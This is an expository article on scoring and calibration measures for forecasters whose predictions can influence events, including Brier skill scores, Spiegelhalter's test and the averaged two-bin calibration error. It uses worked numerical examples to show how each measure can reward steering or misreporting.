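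In the next step of the proof, a decision-maker adopts the easy plan only if the forecaster gives it a 0.8 chance, and otherwise adopts the even-odds plan. An honest forecaster earns 0.75, while one who falsely reports 0.8 earns 0.90. The problem remains when the decision is partly random. If the honest forecasts lead to the easy plan 10 per cent of the time and the false one leads to it 60 per cent of the time, the expected scores are 0.77 and 0.84. No score that meets the condition is safe for all decision rules, because for each such score some rule of this kind rewards dishonesty. The result excludes constant scores, which pass trivially.

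A manager who responds to one particular wrong number would be unusual, and the theorem does not imply that sensible managers will face the same trouble. It rules out only a guarantee that holds without knowledge of how decisions depend on forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues studied random influence functions and found dishonesty under almost every smooth pattern of influence, though often in small amounts.

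If the decision rule is known, one solution is to pay the forecaster according to the value the decision-maker obtains, as Boeken and colleagues discuss. In the example with two plans, let success be worth 1. A truthful forecaster then expects 0.5, and one who diverts the manager to the worse plan expects 0.25. On its own, this payment does not ensure accurate forecasts, since a forecast of 0.9 for the better plan leads to the same choice and the same pay as the correct 0.5.

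So they add a strictly proper score, scaled down until it can't outweigh the difference in value between any two actions. With the Brier-based score multiplied by 0.2, the forecaster earns 0.65 for telling the truth, 0.62 for exaggerating to 0.9, and 0.41 for diverting the principal to the worse plan. The principal has to know a lower bound on the difference in value, and forecasts for the rejected plans still go untested. The arrangement also fails the indifference test by design, because the forecaster now gains when the plan succeeds. That may be harmless if advice is the forecaster's only means of influence, but it is close to McCarthy's solution of selling the contractor the business.

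For principals who want a forecaster without such an interest, the same paper proposes penalizing the forecaster only for the estimated gap between the forecast and the true event rate. Estimating that gap requires repeated outcomes. The paper also mentions work by Hudson on scoring competing forecasters against each other.

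## Skill scores and other adjustments for difficulty

A Brier score as good as 0.085 may only mean that the questions were easy. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an essay in the journal of the forecasting website Metaculus, points out that even a forecaster who knew the exact probability of every event would do no better than 0.085 if those probabilities were all 0.906 or 0.094. People who compare forecasters therefore often adjust scores for the difficulty of the events. Since steering improves a score by making events easier to predict, such an adjustment might also remove the gain from steering, depending on how it measures difficulty.

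### A reference fixed in advance

The usual adjustment is the Brier skill score,

BSS = 1 − BS/BSref,

where BS is the forecaster's average Brier score and BSref is the average Brier score of a reference forecast, usually the base rate. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. Gneiting and Raftery explain that atmospheric scientists introduced skill scores because some places and seasons are more predictable than others, which makes raw scores hard to compare. According to Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the UK Met Office both use them as headline measures. Medical researchers call the same quantity the index of prediction accuracy, as Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) note in *Weighted Brier Score*.

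If BSref is fixed in advance, the skill score is the Brier score on another scale. With BSref at 0.25, the best announcement in Example 1 is still 0.65, with a skill score of 0.045, compared with 0.040 for the honest 0.60. In Example 2, announcing 0.5 gives a skill score of 0 and announcing 0.9 gives 0.64. The adjustment accounts for how hard such events used to be to forecast, but a forecaster who makes them easier to forecast still gets a better score.

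A principal could instead fix the reference forecast, say at a historical rate c, and score it on the same events as the forecaster. Wheatcroft recommends reporting the difference between the two scores rather than their ratio, which is biased in small samples. For example, if two equally good systems make ten temperature forecasts each, with normally distributed errors, the expected skill of one relative to the other is −0.25 instead of 0. Using the difference avoids this bias but still rewards steering. An honest forecaster's expected lead over the reference is (q − c)², so the forecaster gains by moving an event's probability away from the historical rate.

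Scoring the lead over a reference forecast can be worse than making no adjustment. Suppose that one bank in ten used to fail, so c = 0.1. In Example 2, the expected lead is then 0.16 for announcing 0.5 and 0.64 for announcing 0.9. Pushing the bank towards failure therefore gains the forecaster 0.48, three times as much as under the plain Brier score. A reference of 0.7 would give both announcements the same expected lead, but only because it happens to have the same effect as the earlier fine of 0.4.

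### A reference taken from the same events

Analysts often have no independent record, so they use the base rate b of the events they are scoring as the reference forecast. BSref is then b(1 − b), the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition, and the skill score equals (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty. The rain forecaster who used 0.2 and 0.8 gets (0.09 − 0.01)/0.24 = 0.33. Recalibrating those forecasts raises the score to 0.375. The forecaster who says 0.4 every morning gets 0, so the skill score passes the informativeness test.

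A skill score also removes the incentive for one kind of steering. The forecaster who made it rain on 95 days in 100 no longer gains by it, because the reference forecast of 0.95 has the same low penalty and the skill is therefore zero.

More generally, suppose that a forecaster makes the same announcement p about a large number of similar events, and that each of them then has probability f(p). The base rate will be close to f(p), so

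BSS = −(p − f(p))²/[f(p)(1 − f(p))].

This is zero at every fixed point and negative everywhere else. In Example 1, with many appeals instead of one, the honest 0.60 earns 0 and the exaggerated 0.65 earns about −0.006. In Example 2 both announcements earn 0. As long as the forecaster treats all the events alike, the skill score passes both the honesty test and the indifference test. (If the forecaster makes the events certain, the formula becomes 0/0 and there is no skill score at all.)

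In Example 1, honest forecasting still scores best when the forecaster can give different probabilities for different appeals. Announcing 0.5 for half of the appeals and 0.7 for the rest makes the true probabilities 0.575 and 0.625. Each forecast is then off by 0.075, while the true probabilities differ from their average by only 0.025, so the forecaster loses more in reliability than it gains in resolution.

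When influence is stronger, a forecaster can earn a higher skill score with false forecasts. Suppose that publishing p makes an appeal's chance of success 0.24 + 0.6p. The only fixed point is again 0.60, and announcing it for every appeal earns a skill of 0. A forecaster who instead announces certain success for 60 per cent of the appeals and certain failure for the rest earns 0.20, although the true chances are then 0.84 and 0.24 and every announcement is false. When influence is linear, false announcements of this kind raise the skill score once the slope of influence exceeds one half.

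### Paying the forecaster to drive events apart

The skill score cancels the reward for shifting the probabilities of all events in the same direction, but it still rewards raising some and lowering others. Suppose a large batch of events would each have happened with probability 0.5, and a forecaster pushes half of them up to 0.9 and the other half down to 0.1. The base rate is still 0.5, so the reference penalty is still 0.25. The forecaster's penalty falls to 0.09, which gives a skill of 0.64.

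| What the forecaster brings about and honestly announces | Brier score | Reference score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every event at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Every event at 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Half at 0.5, half at 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Half at 0.1, half at 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The third row is Example 2 with many shaky banks. A forecaster who announces 0.5 for half of them and 0.9 for the other half scores 0.19. The best mix, 0.9 for five banks in every eight and 0.5 for the rest, scores 0.20. The banks are all alike, so the forecaster can choose at random which ones to harm with a forecast of 0.9. Every forecast is accurate, and the record looks the same as that of an analyst who had found out which banks were weak.

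Uniform batches therefore aren't stable when the forecaster can influence individual events. If every event in a large batch has probability b, moving one of them to q raises the total skill (the skill score times the number of events) by (q − b)²/[b(1 − b)], which is positive whether q is above or below b. The base rate of the other events in effect replaces the historical rate c, and the forecaster again gains more the further an event moves from it.

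### Hedging by forecasters without influence

Meteorologists had a different objection, that skill scores encourage hedging, which Brier had wanted to stop. In *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (1973), Murphy examined one skill score for individual forecasts and another for collections of forecasts, and showed that neither is proper. The individual version can encourage considerable hedging. The collective version generally encourages only a little, and less as the collection grows, so that it is approximately strictly proper for collections of 100 or more.

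Calculating skill separately for each event can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose an analyst divides the penalty on each forecast by the base-rate forecast's penalty for the same event, averages these ratios, and subtracts the average from 1 to get a skill score. Where it rains on one day in five, the base-rate forecast of 0.2 receives a penalty of 0.64 on a wet day and 0.04 on a dry one, so errors on dry days count 16 times as much as errors of the same size on wet days. A forecaster who knows only the base rate does best by announcing about 0.015 instead of 0.2, which gives an expected skill of 0.69.

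The collective version divides only once, after averaging, but the outcome of each event still affects the reference. With a batch of two events, the skill score is defined only if exactly one of them happens, since otherwise the reference penalty is zero. If the two events are independent and have the same probability, each is equally likely to be the one that happened, so the best forecast is 0.5 for both, whatever the forecaster believes that probability to be.

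A single outcome matters less in larger batches. A forecaster who believes that ten independent events each have probability 0.7 should announce about 0.73, leaving aside batches in which all or none of them happen. With a hundred events, the best announcement is 0.704. This agrees with Murphy's result, and it also means a principal needs a large batch before the skill score can cancel even uniform steering.

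### Why ignorant forecasts cannot all score zero

Forecasters who have no idea which days will be wet don't all get a skill score of zero. In the town where it rains on 40 days in every 100, someone who always says 0.4 gets 0, someone who always says 0.5 gets −0.04, and someone who tosses a coin each morning to announce either certain rain or certain dry weather gets −1.08.

Meteorologists call a score equitable if all such unskilled forecasts have the same expected score. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove that no score can be both proper and equitable if it is an average of separate scores for each event. Let S₁(p) be the penalty for a forecast of p when the event happens, and S₀(p) the penalty when it doesn't. In a place with base rate b, the long-run penalty for always saying p is

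bS₁(p) + (1 − b)S₀(p).

The score can't be both equitable and strictly proper, because equitability requires this expression to have the same value for every p, while strict propriety requires it to have its only minimum at p = b, the honest report for someone who believes the probability is b.

When the base rate is exactly one half, the absolute error is equitable, because every constant forecast has an expected error of 0.5. But it is improper, because it rewards forecasters for rounding their beliefs to 0 or 1. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety the more fundamental requirement and would give up equitability when scoring probability forecasts. They suspect that the two requirements also conflict for skill scores whose reference comes from the sample, but their proof doesn't cover these scores.

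Equitability is easy to confuse with the indifference test, but it compares different ignorant reports about the same events, while the indifference test compares honest reports about events with different probabilities. The skill score for a uniform batch passes the indifference test but is not equitable, because honest announcements of 0.5 and 0.9 both earn zero while a false one earns less. This combination suits an influential forecaster, who needs a reason to avoid false announcements. Jolliffe and Stephenson's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a batch score that encourages honesty and passes the indifference test.

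Their result does make a positive skill score harder to interpret. They suggest either requiring a forecasting system to beat the best of all possible unskilled forecasts, or comparing systems with each other and avoiding the word "skill". Neither remedy helps with steering, because a forecaster who makes the banks' outcomes diverge actually beats every constant forecast.

### False skill from different climates

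Weather services ran into the same problem without influencing the weather, because the probability of an event already differs between climates. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine a planet with two small islands where no one can forecast anything beyond the local climate. Daily temperatures vary around a mean of +α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The event is a temperature above zero. Their simulated forecasts for each island are random draws from that island's climate, so a sensible measure should show no skill.

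When Hamill and Juras pooled 40,000 days from each island, the Brier skill score rose steadily with α because the reference forecast used the combined rate of 0.5 for both islands. If α is 1.28, the chance of a temperature above zero is 0.9 on one island and 0.1 on the other, and a forecaster who knows only which island is which scores 0.64. The steering forecaster got the same score by pushing half the events up and the other half down.

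Hamill and Juras found a similar effect in real data. They used the equitable threat score, a measure of yes-or-no forecasts that is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones. They applied it to forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the contiguous United States, using January and February data from 1979 to 2003. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often such rain fell and averaged the groups' scores.

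Although the forecasts really are better than a single national rate, Hamill and Juras, in their slides for *Measuring forecast skill*, advise against calculating skill from the pooled data because this counts differences in climate as forecasting ability. They recommend calculating skill separately for places with different climates and averaging the results. Alternatively, analysts can choose events that are equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median.

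These remedies work for weather because analysts know which island each forecast was for. With the shaky banks, the principal would need to know which ones the forecaster had influenced. Sorting them by region or size wouldn't help, because the forecaster could still push some banks in each group toward failure and others toward survival. Sorting them by forecast would remove the reward for steering, since banks given 0.9 would be compared with a group rate of 0.9. But it would also give a skill score of zero to an analyst who had honestly identified the weak banks.

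Pooling also gives more weight to places where the outcomes vary more. In a second experiment by Hamill and Juras, the event was a temperature above 2. The forecasts were useless on one island and had a correlation of 0.9 with the actual temperatures on the other. When both islands had the same spread of temperatures, their threat scores were about 0 and 0.42, and the pooled score was 0.19. Tripling the spread on the second island made the event about nine times as common there and raised that island's score to 0.53. The pooled score rose to 0.50, so the first island barely affected it.

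An influential forecaster could exploit this by making the events it can foresee more varied. Suppose it knows in advance exactly which of 50 banks will fail, but knows only that each of another 50 has a 0.1 chance of failing. If a tenth of the first group fail, the reference penalty is 0.09, the forecaster's is 0.045, and the skill is 0.5. If the forecaster arranges for half of the first group to fail, and still knows which ones, its own penalty stays at 0.045 but the reference penalty rises to 0.21 and the skill to 0.79. The 20 extra failures wouldn't improve its plain Brier score, so in this case the adjustment creates an incentive to cause them.

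### Adding back the forecaster's stated uncertainty

Difficulty can also be measured from the forecast itself. Someone who announces p, and means it, expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p). The principal can therefore pay the forecaster this expected penalty minus the actual one:

p(1 − p) − (p − y)² = (2p − 1)(y − p).

A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.08 if the event happens and −0.72 if it doesn't, which averages to zero if the true probability is 0.9. Every honest forecast likewise averages zero, so the honest-score curve is flat and the score passes the indifference test.

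But the score isn't proper, as Metaculus Journal acknowledges. The right-hand side of the formula is what the forecaster would gain by buying 2p − 1 lottery tickets at a price of p each, where each ticket pays 1 if the event happens. The forecaster sets both the price and the number of tickets by choosing p. An honest price gives no expected profit, while understating the probability gives an expected profit on each ticket. But understating it also reduces the number of tickets, which reaches zero at p = 0.5.

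If the true probability is q and the forecaster has no influence, the expected pay for reporting p is (2p − 1)(q − p). This is highest when p is halfway between q and 0.5, so the best report is q/2 + 1/4. For an event with a 0.9 chance, the forecaster does best by announcing 0.7, which has an expected pay of 0.08.

This also brings back the incentive to steer the outcome, because the expected pay with the best report is ½(q − ½)². Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster gains (q − ½)² when an event moves from even odds to q, so the adjustment halves the reward for certainty and also makes the forecaster dishonest. The adjusted score is the Brier score at half strength with the probabilities relabelled. If a forecaster announces q/2 + 1/4 to convey q, the pay for every outcome is exactly ½(0.25 − B), where B is the Brier penalty for q.

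If a proper score grades events one at a time and gives honest forecasts the same expected score at every probability, it must give essentially the same score whatever the forecast or outcome. Any other adjustment that equalizes the expected scores of honest forecasts must therefore give some dishonest forecast a higher expected score than the honest one.

In Example 1 the expected score is (2p − 1)(0.45 − 0.75p), which is zero at 0.50 and 0.60 and highest at 0.55. Announcing 0.55 makes the true probability 0.5875, so the forecast is 0.0375 too low. Under the Brier score it was too high by the same amount.

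In Example 2 both announcements earn zero, because both are accurate and the forecaster has no others to choose from. But the forecaster is tempted again if they can change the bank's chance of failure by other means. Someone who secretly spreads a rumour that raises this chance to 0.9, and then announces 0.7, has an expected score of 0.08, as long as the announcement itself doesn't affect the chance of failure.

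### Comparing actual and implied scores over a batch

A principal with many forecasts can avoid rewarding understatement by penalizing any gap between the actual Brier score and the implied one, in either direction. This is the idea behind a calibration test that the statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed in 1986, in a paper on prediction for patients and clinical trials. As Zhu and colleagues set it out, the total gap over all the forecasts is

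Σ(y − p)(1 − 2p),

and dividing it by its standard deviation, √[Σ(1 − 2p)²p(1 − p)], gives a statistic Z. For calibrated forecasts, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The test needs no bins, which is a practical advantage when forecasts take many different values.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 0.2 probability of rain on 50 days and 0.8 on another 50, and it rains on 15 of the first 50 days and 35 of the second. The forecasts are overconfident in both groups. The gap is 5 × 0.6 + (−5) × (−0.6) = 6 and its standard deviation is 2.4, so Z is 2.5, which would be unlikely for a calibrated forecaster.

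If the principal deducts Z² from the forecaster's pay, an honest forecaster expects to lose about 1 whether the events are likely, unlikely or mixed. The forecaster also gains nothing by making some events more likely and others less likely. The scheme therefore passes the indifference test over a large batch, unless every forecast in the batch is 0, 0.5 or 1, which leaves Z undefined.

Many false forecasts do just as well. The rain forecaster from the earlier table said 0.2 when the rate was 0.1, and 0.8 when it was 0.7. The two groups contribute −5 × 0.6 and −5 × (−0.6), which add up to zero. The forecasts were ten points too high on all 100 days, but the actual and implied Brier scores are both 0.16, so the test has no power to detect the error. *Spiegelhalter’s Z-test*, part of the documentation for the calibration software package calzone, warns that the test has limited power against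 shifts in how common the event is.

Constant forecasts of 0.5 are even harder to catch this way, because their actual and implied Brier scores are both 0.25 whatever happens. In a large batch of Example 1 appeals, the average gap between the two scores is zero for the honest announcement of 0.60. It is also zero for an announcement of 0.50, even though 57.5 per cent of the appeals then succeed.

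Choosing another proper score moves this blind spot but does not remove it. Zhu and colleagues construct a weighted version of the test for doctors who care more about some risk thresholds than others. It replaces 1 − 2p with a factor that is positive for a forecast of 0 and negative for a forecast of 1. If the weighting is smooth, the factor must be zero at some probability in between, and a forecaster who always announces that probability will never show a gap.

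How well the test works depends on where the forecasts come from. The calzone developers simulated 10,000 batches of 1,000 calibrated forecasts, and the test wrongly rejected 4.9 per cent of the batches, close to the intended 5 per cent. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) applied the test to statistical models using the same data they were fitted to. There, the test almost never rejected correct models, but it also missed models that were wrong. This is probably because fitting a logistic regression balances its errors across the data, which leaves little imbalance for the test to detect.

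They also applied the test to a model of low birth weight, based on 188 births, that omitted two known interactions between risk factors. The p-value was 0.873, which gave no sign of a problem. Most of the other tests they tried also missed the problem, but a smoothed plot of predicted against actual rates showed that the model's predictions alternated between too high and too low. Similarly, a forecaster whose pay depends on the total gap has a reason to balance its errors instead of removing them.

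Even if such balancing were impossible, a principal who paid only for closing the gap would not reward knowledge. The forecaster who says 0.4 every morning and the recalibrated one who can tell wet days from dry ones both have a gap of zero, so the payment gives neither a reason to study the weather.

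## Rewarding calibration over a batch of forecasts

Spiegelhalter's test can miss false forecasts because errors in one group offset errors in another. Murphy's reliability term avoids this by squaring each group's calibration error before averaging. A principal could therefore pay forecasters for a low reliability term and ignore resolution and uncertainty.

### Paying for the reliability term alone

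In a very large group of forecasts, the events happen at a rate practically equal to their average probability, so every calibrated forecaster has a reliability term of zero and the scheme passes the indifference test. In Example 2, a forecaster who announces 0.9 for many shaky banks gets the same reward as one who announces 0.5. Pushing half of a batch up to 0.9 and the other half down to 0.1, which earned a skill score of 0.64, gains nothing under this scheme.

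It also passes the honesty test in Example 1. If the forecaster announces p for every appeal, the penalty is (p − f(p))² = 0.5625(p − 0.6)², which is zero only at p = 0.60. Giving different numbers to different appeals doesn't help, because the principal compares each number with the success rate among the appeals that received it. Under strong influence, false announcements of certain success and certain failure earned a skill score of 0.20. The reliability term gives those announcements a penalty of 0.038, compared with zero for announcing 0.60 throughout.

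But the scheme fails the informativeness test completely, since the forecaster who says 0.4 every morning gets full marks. Someone who can tell wet days from dry ones could also switch to 0.4 every day, without revealing which days are likely to be wet, and score just as well. Honest forecasts are therefore among the highest-scoring, but so is any set of numbers that is right on average within each group. Good calibration also doesn't show that a forecast was harmless, since forecasts that shape events, such as some medical risk scores, can be calibrated too.

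### What remains in finite batches

In a finite batch, even an honest forecaster can expect a penalty. If 50 banks each have a 0.5 chance of failing, the number that fail may well be 22 or 29 instead of 25. For a group of n_k independent events with probability q, the squared gap between the forecast and the observed rate averages q(1 − q)/n_k. The group has weight n_k/N in the reliability term, so it contributes q(1 − q)/N whatever its size. The expected penalty for honest forecasts is therefore 1/N times the sum of q(1 − q) over the groups.

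This sum is smaller when events are more certain, so some of the old temptation survives. Suppose a principal keeps separate records for 50 northern banks and 50 southern ones. If every bank has a 0.5 chance of failing, the expected penalty is (0.25 + 0.25)/100 = 0.005. A forecaster who pushes the northern banks up to 0.9 and the southern ones down to 0.1 lowers it to (0.09 + 0.09)/100 = 0.0018. The gain of 0.0032 is one fiftieth of the gain under the Brier score, which is 0.16. (A principal who observes several outcomes with the same probability can estimate the sampling term and subtract it.)

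The formula also gives the forecaster an incentive, unrelated to steering, to use fewer groups, because each group adds to the penalty. If the principal groups the banks by forecast instead of by region, a hundred forecasts of 0.5 form a single group and the expected penalty falls from 0.005 to 0.0025. The forecaster can then merge groups by giving the same forecast for events that have different probabilities.

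### Why the usual measures reward misreporting

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show how large this second temptation can be. Their example uses the expected calibration error, the standard measure in machine learning. This measure groups forecasts by exact value, takes the absolute gap between each value and how often the events in that group happened, and averages these gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

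Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and no two are the same. An honest forecaster gives every event a different number, so each forecast is in a group of its own. The event rate in each group is either 0 or 1, so the gap between the forecast and the event rate is at least 1/3 and averages about 0.48. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time has a single group, in which the gap is only sampling error and averages about 0.04 for 100 events. Even someone who always says 0.55, which is too high on average, does far better than the honest forecaster, with an average gap of about 0.06.

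Hartline and colleagues prove that the problem affects all the calibration measures known before theirs. Replacing a forecaster's numbers with their average never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes, and often lowers it, because errors in opposite directions cancel when all the forecasts are in a single group. They give the example of a doctor who estimates the risk that a tumour is malignant. If a hospital judged the doctor by such a measure, patients could not assume that the stated risk was the doctor's real opinion.

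Analysts usually respond by sorting forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.10, so that each group is reasonably large. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In their example, the events' probabilities are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. With 1,000 events and 20 bins, the expected calibration error is about 0.044 for an honest forecaster and about 0.010 for someone who always says 0.5. The ratio of the first error to the second grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins.

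The choice of bins can reverse a comparison between real systems. Lu and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, and saved copies at many stages of training. For one network, the choice between 5 and 2,000 bins determined whether the more accurate copies appeared better or worse calibrated under the usual binned error.

### The averaged two-bin error

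The remedy proposed by Hartline and colleagues is the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB. For N forecasts it works as follows.

1. Draw a cut-off at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
2. Put the forecasts below the cut-off in one bin and the rest in the other.
3. In each bin, add up the forecasts, subtract the number of events that happened, and square the result.
4. Add the two squares and divide by N².

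The ATB is the average of this quantity over all possible cut-offs, which a computer can calculate exactly without drawing any random numbers.

The rain forecaster from the earlier table said 0.2 on 50 days, 5 of them wet, and 0.8 on another 50, 35 of them wet. The forecasts add up to 10 in the low group and 40 in the high group, so each total exceeds the number of wet days by 5. A cut-off between 0.2 and 0.8 separates the groups, and the squared differences add up to 5² + 5² = 50. Any other cut-off leaves all the forecasts in one bin and gives 10² = 100. The cut-off separates the groups with probability 0.6, so the ATB is (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100)/10,000 = 0.007. Spiegelhalter's statistic was exactly zero for these forecasts.

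The cut-off has to vary because a single bin would compare only the total of all the forecasts with the total number of events, so a forecaster who was too low on some days and too high on others could receive no penalty. Hartline and colleagues prove that their measure is complete, meaning that the expected error of calibrated forecasts tends to zero as the batch grows, and sound, meaning that the expected error of miscalibrated forecasts doesn't. The Brier score isn't complete, since honest forecasts of fair coin flips score 0.25 each however many there are.

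They call a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimises the expected error. The proof for the ATB uses only the fact that the variances of independent outcomes add up. Let p_i be the forecast for event i, q_i its true probability, and y_i the outcome. For any cut-off, the difference that step 3 squares in each bin is

Σ(p_i − y_i) = Σ(p_i − q_i) + Σ(q_i − y_i),

where the sums run over the forecasts in that bin. The first sum on the right is fixed once the forecaster has reported. The second is pure chance, with mean zero and variance Σq_i(1 − q_i). The expected square is therefore

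[Σ(p_i − q_i)]² + Σq_i(1 − q_i).

Across the two bins, the variance terms total the sum of q_i(1 − q_i) over all N events, no matter how the forecasts were divided. The other terms can't be negative, and honest reporting makes them zero, so no other report has a lower expected error.

The ordinary reliability term fails at this last step because it divides each group's square by the size of the group, which makes the chance part of the penalty depend on the number of groups. Without that division, each event contributes its own variance exactly once, and the forecaster no longer gains by lumping forecasts together.

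The proof that the ATB is truthful concerns its average over independent outcomes, so the ATB can still get worse on a particular sequence as forecasts move closer to the outcomes. A truthful score for a single event can't do this, and Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that a truthful calibration measure may seem impossible at first. Suppose events alternate between not happening and happening. Forecasting 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, and so is predicting each outcome with certainty. Forecasting 0.25 and 0.75 in turn is badly calibrated, even though these forecasts are closer to the outcomes than 0.5 is. Switching to them from 0.5 raises the ATB from 0 to about 0.016.

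### What information earns

The honest forecaster's expected ATB is 1/N² times the sum of q_i(1 − q_i), which is the expected Brier score divided by N. Lu and colleagues show that the same relation holds for every calibrated forecaster when the events in the batch are independent random draws. They also extend it to forecasts with many possible outcomes.

In the rain example, suppose the chance of rain each morning is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. Over 100 days, a forecaster who knows which it is each morning expects an ATB of 0.0015, and one who always says 0.4 expects 0.0024. The difference is the variance of the true probabilities, 0.09, divided by 100. The ATB therefore passes the informativeness test, but the margin shrinks as the batch grows.

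Lu and colleagues also prove a batch version of Bröcker's result about forecasters who could imitate others by adding noise. If both forecasters are calibrated, no truthful batch measure gives the better-informed one a higher expected error. They use this to explain why the choice of bins mattered much less when they measured their image classifiers with truthful errors. Under these measures, more accurate classifiers also had lower calibration errors. The results were stable because, among nearly calibrated classifiers, the truthful error mostly measures accuracy. Lu and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for systems with large calibration errors, such as language models after instruction tuning.

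The reward for information is also of limited use. Suppose a forecaster learns that 53 of the next 100 days have a 0.7 chance of rain and 47 have a 0.1 chance, but not which days are which. The average chance is 0.418. If the forecaster announces 0.418 every day, the forecasts and the true probabilities have the same total, and every cut-off leaves all the forecasts in one bin. The expected ATB is then the same as for someone who knows the chance of rain on each day. The measure rewards knowing how many wet days to expect, which doesn't help anyone choose a day that is likely to be dry.

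Hartline and colleagues prove that honesty is the single best policy if the forecaster must choose a rule for turning evidence into forecasts before seeing which events are in the batch. This result does not apply to a forecaster who knows the whole batch in advance.

### When the forecasts move the events

The proof assumes that the forecast does not affect the probability of any event. The results below for influential forecasters are newly derived here and do not appear in the paper by Hartline and colleagues.

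In Example 1, suppose the forecaster makes one common announcement p for N independent appeals, and each then succeeds with probability f(p). All the forecasts are in the same bin, so the expected ATB is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))/N.

When every appeal gets the same announcement, this is also the expected reliability term. The first part is smallest at 0.60, while the second part rewards the forecaster for making success more certain. Differentiating gives a best announcement of 0.60 + 0.05/(1.125N − 0.125) for N appeals. This is 0.65 for one appeal (the same as under the Brier score), 0.6045 for ten, and 0.6004 for a hundred.

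The batch works because, when every announcement is too high by the same amount, the errors add up before they are squared, while the benefit of greater certainty only adds up event by event. A forecaster who can treat appeals differently can avoid part of this penalty. In a batch of 100, announcing 0.65 for one appeal and 0.60 for the other 99 scores slightly better than announcing 0.6004 for all of them. In both cases the exaggerations total roughly 0.05. A large batch therefore limits the total exaggeration, but any one forecast may still be wrong by several percentage points.

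In Example 2, the expected ATB is 0.25/N if the forecaster announces 0.5 for every bank and 0.09/N if the forecaster announces 0.9. The forecaster therefore gains 0.16/N by steering. For a hundred banks this is 0.0016, about what the forecaster would lose by overstating every bank's chance of failure by four percentage points.

But the reward for information is just as small. Suppose again that inspecting a bank's books would show a chance of failure of either 0.9 or 0.1. The variance of these probabilities is 0.16, so inspecting all the banks also gains 0.16/N. The two gains are equal for every N, as they were under the Brier score. If a principal multiplies the payments by N to make the inspections worthwhile, starting runs on the banks becomes equally worthwhile.

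| Batch of N similar events | Change in expected Brier score | Change in expected ATB |
|---|---|---|
| Steer every bank from 0.5 to 0.9 | −0.16 | −0.16/N |
| Learn whether each bank is at 0.9 or 0.1 | −0.16 | −0.16/N |
| Overstate every probability by 0.1 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

A large batch makes calibration more important relative to both of the other incentives. This suits a principal whose forecaster already has the relevant information, or will collect it for other reasons, and only needs an incentive to report it without a general bias, but not a principal who must pay for research.

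No other truthful batch measure can separate the two gains either. If the probabilities of all the other events are held fixed, the measure acts as a proper score for the remaining event. The earlier argument then applies, so at least one kind of steering must be rewarded as much as the research.

The calculations also assume that the banks fail independently. If a recession would make many of them fail together, a large batch contains much less evidence than the same number of independent banks would. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two of 100 banks, the gain from moving all their probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9 is about 0.017, eleven times as large as for independent banks. If the banks all fail or survive together, the gain is again 0.16, because the batch is effectively a single event. Correlation also undermines the proof of truthfulness, since the variance in a bin then depends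 on which events share it.

### Forecasts made in sequence

So far the forecaster has had to submit the whole batch before seeing any outcomes. In weather forecasting and most forecasting tournaments, some outcomes arrive before later forecasts are due. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, show that a forecaster can use those outcomes to repair a poor record by lying in later forecasts.

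The trick is easiest to see with three blocks of 100 events: fair coin flips, then events that certainly won't happen, then events that certainly will. An honest forecaster gives probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 1 respectively. If 56 of the coins come up heads, the event rate for the 0.5 forecasts is 0.56, which looks like a small calibration error.

A dishonest forecaster also says 0.5 for the coins, but says 0.5 for 12 of the events that certainly won't happen as well. Of the 112 events now forecast at 0.5, exactly 56 happened. The forecasts of 0 and 1 are all correct, so the record is perfectly calibrated. If only 44 coins had come up heads, the forecaster could have made the record perfectly calibrated by saying 0.5 for 12 of the events in the third block, which were certain to happen.

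This trick reduces the expected calibration error, several related measures and the ATB to zero, whereas honest forecasts have an expected ATB of about 0.0003. The proof of truthfulness no longer applies because later forecasts depend on earlier chance errors and can cancel them. The trick worsens the Brier score, since each false forecast of 0.5 for an event that is certain adds a penalty of 0.25.

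Events with known outcomes make the trick easy, but it also works without them. Haghtalab and colleagues prove a similar result for any sequence of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. They use the smooth calibration error, which is the largest total the forecast errors can reach when weighted by a function that changes only gradually with the forecast. An honest forecaster's total grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of the logarithm of that number.

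A forecaster who can influence outcomes can improve their calibration by changing those outcomes instead. Suppose a manager gives each of 20 projects a 0.8 chance of finishing late, and 14 of the first 18 do. If the last two finish on time, the late rate is 0.7 and the reliability term is 0.01. If the manager makes both late by delaying their paperwork, the rate becomes 0.8 and the reliability term falls to zero. Had 16 of the first 18 been late, the manager would have had a reason to rush the last two. The reliability term doesn't reward certainty, but it still gives the manager a stake in how each remaining project turns out.

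### Measures that limit the gain from lying

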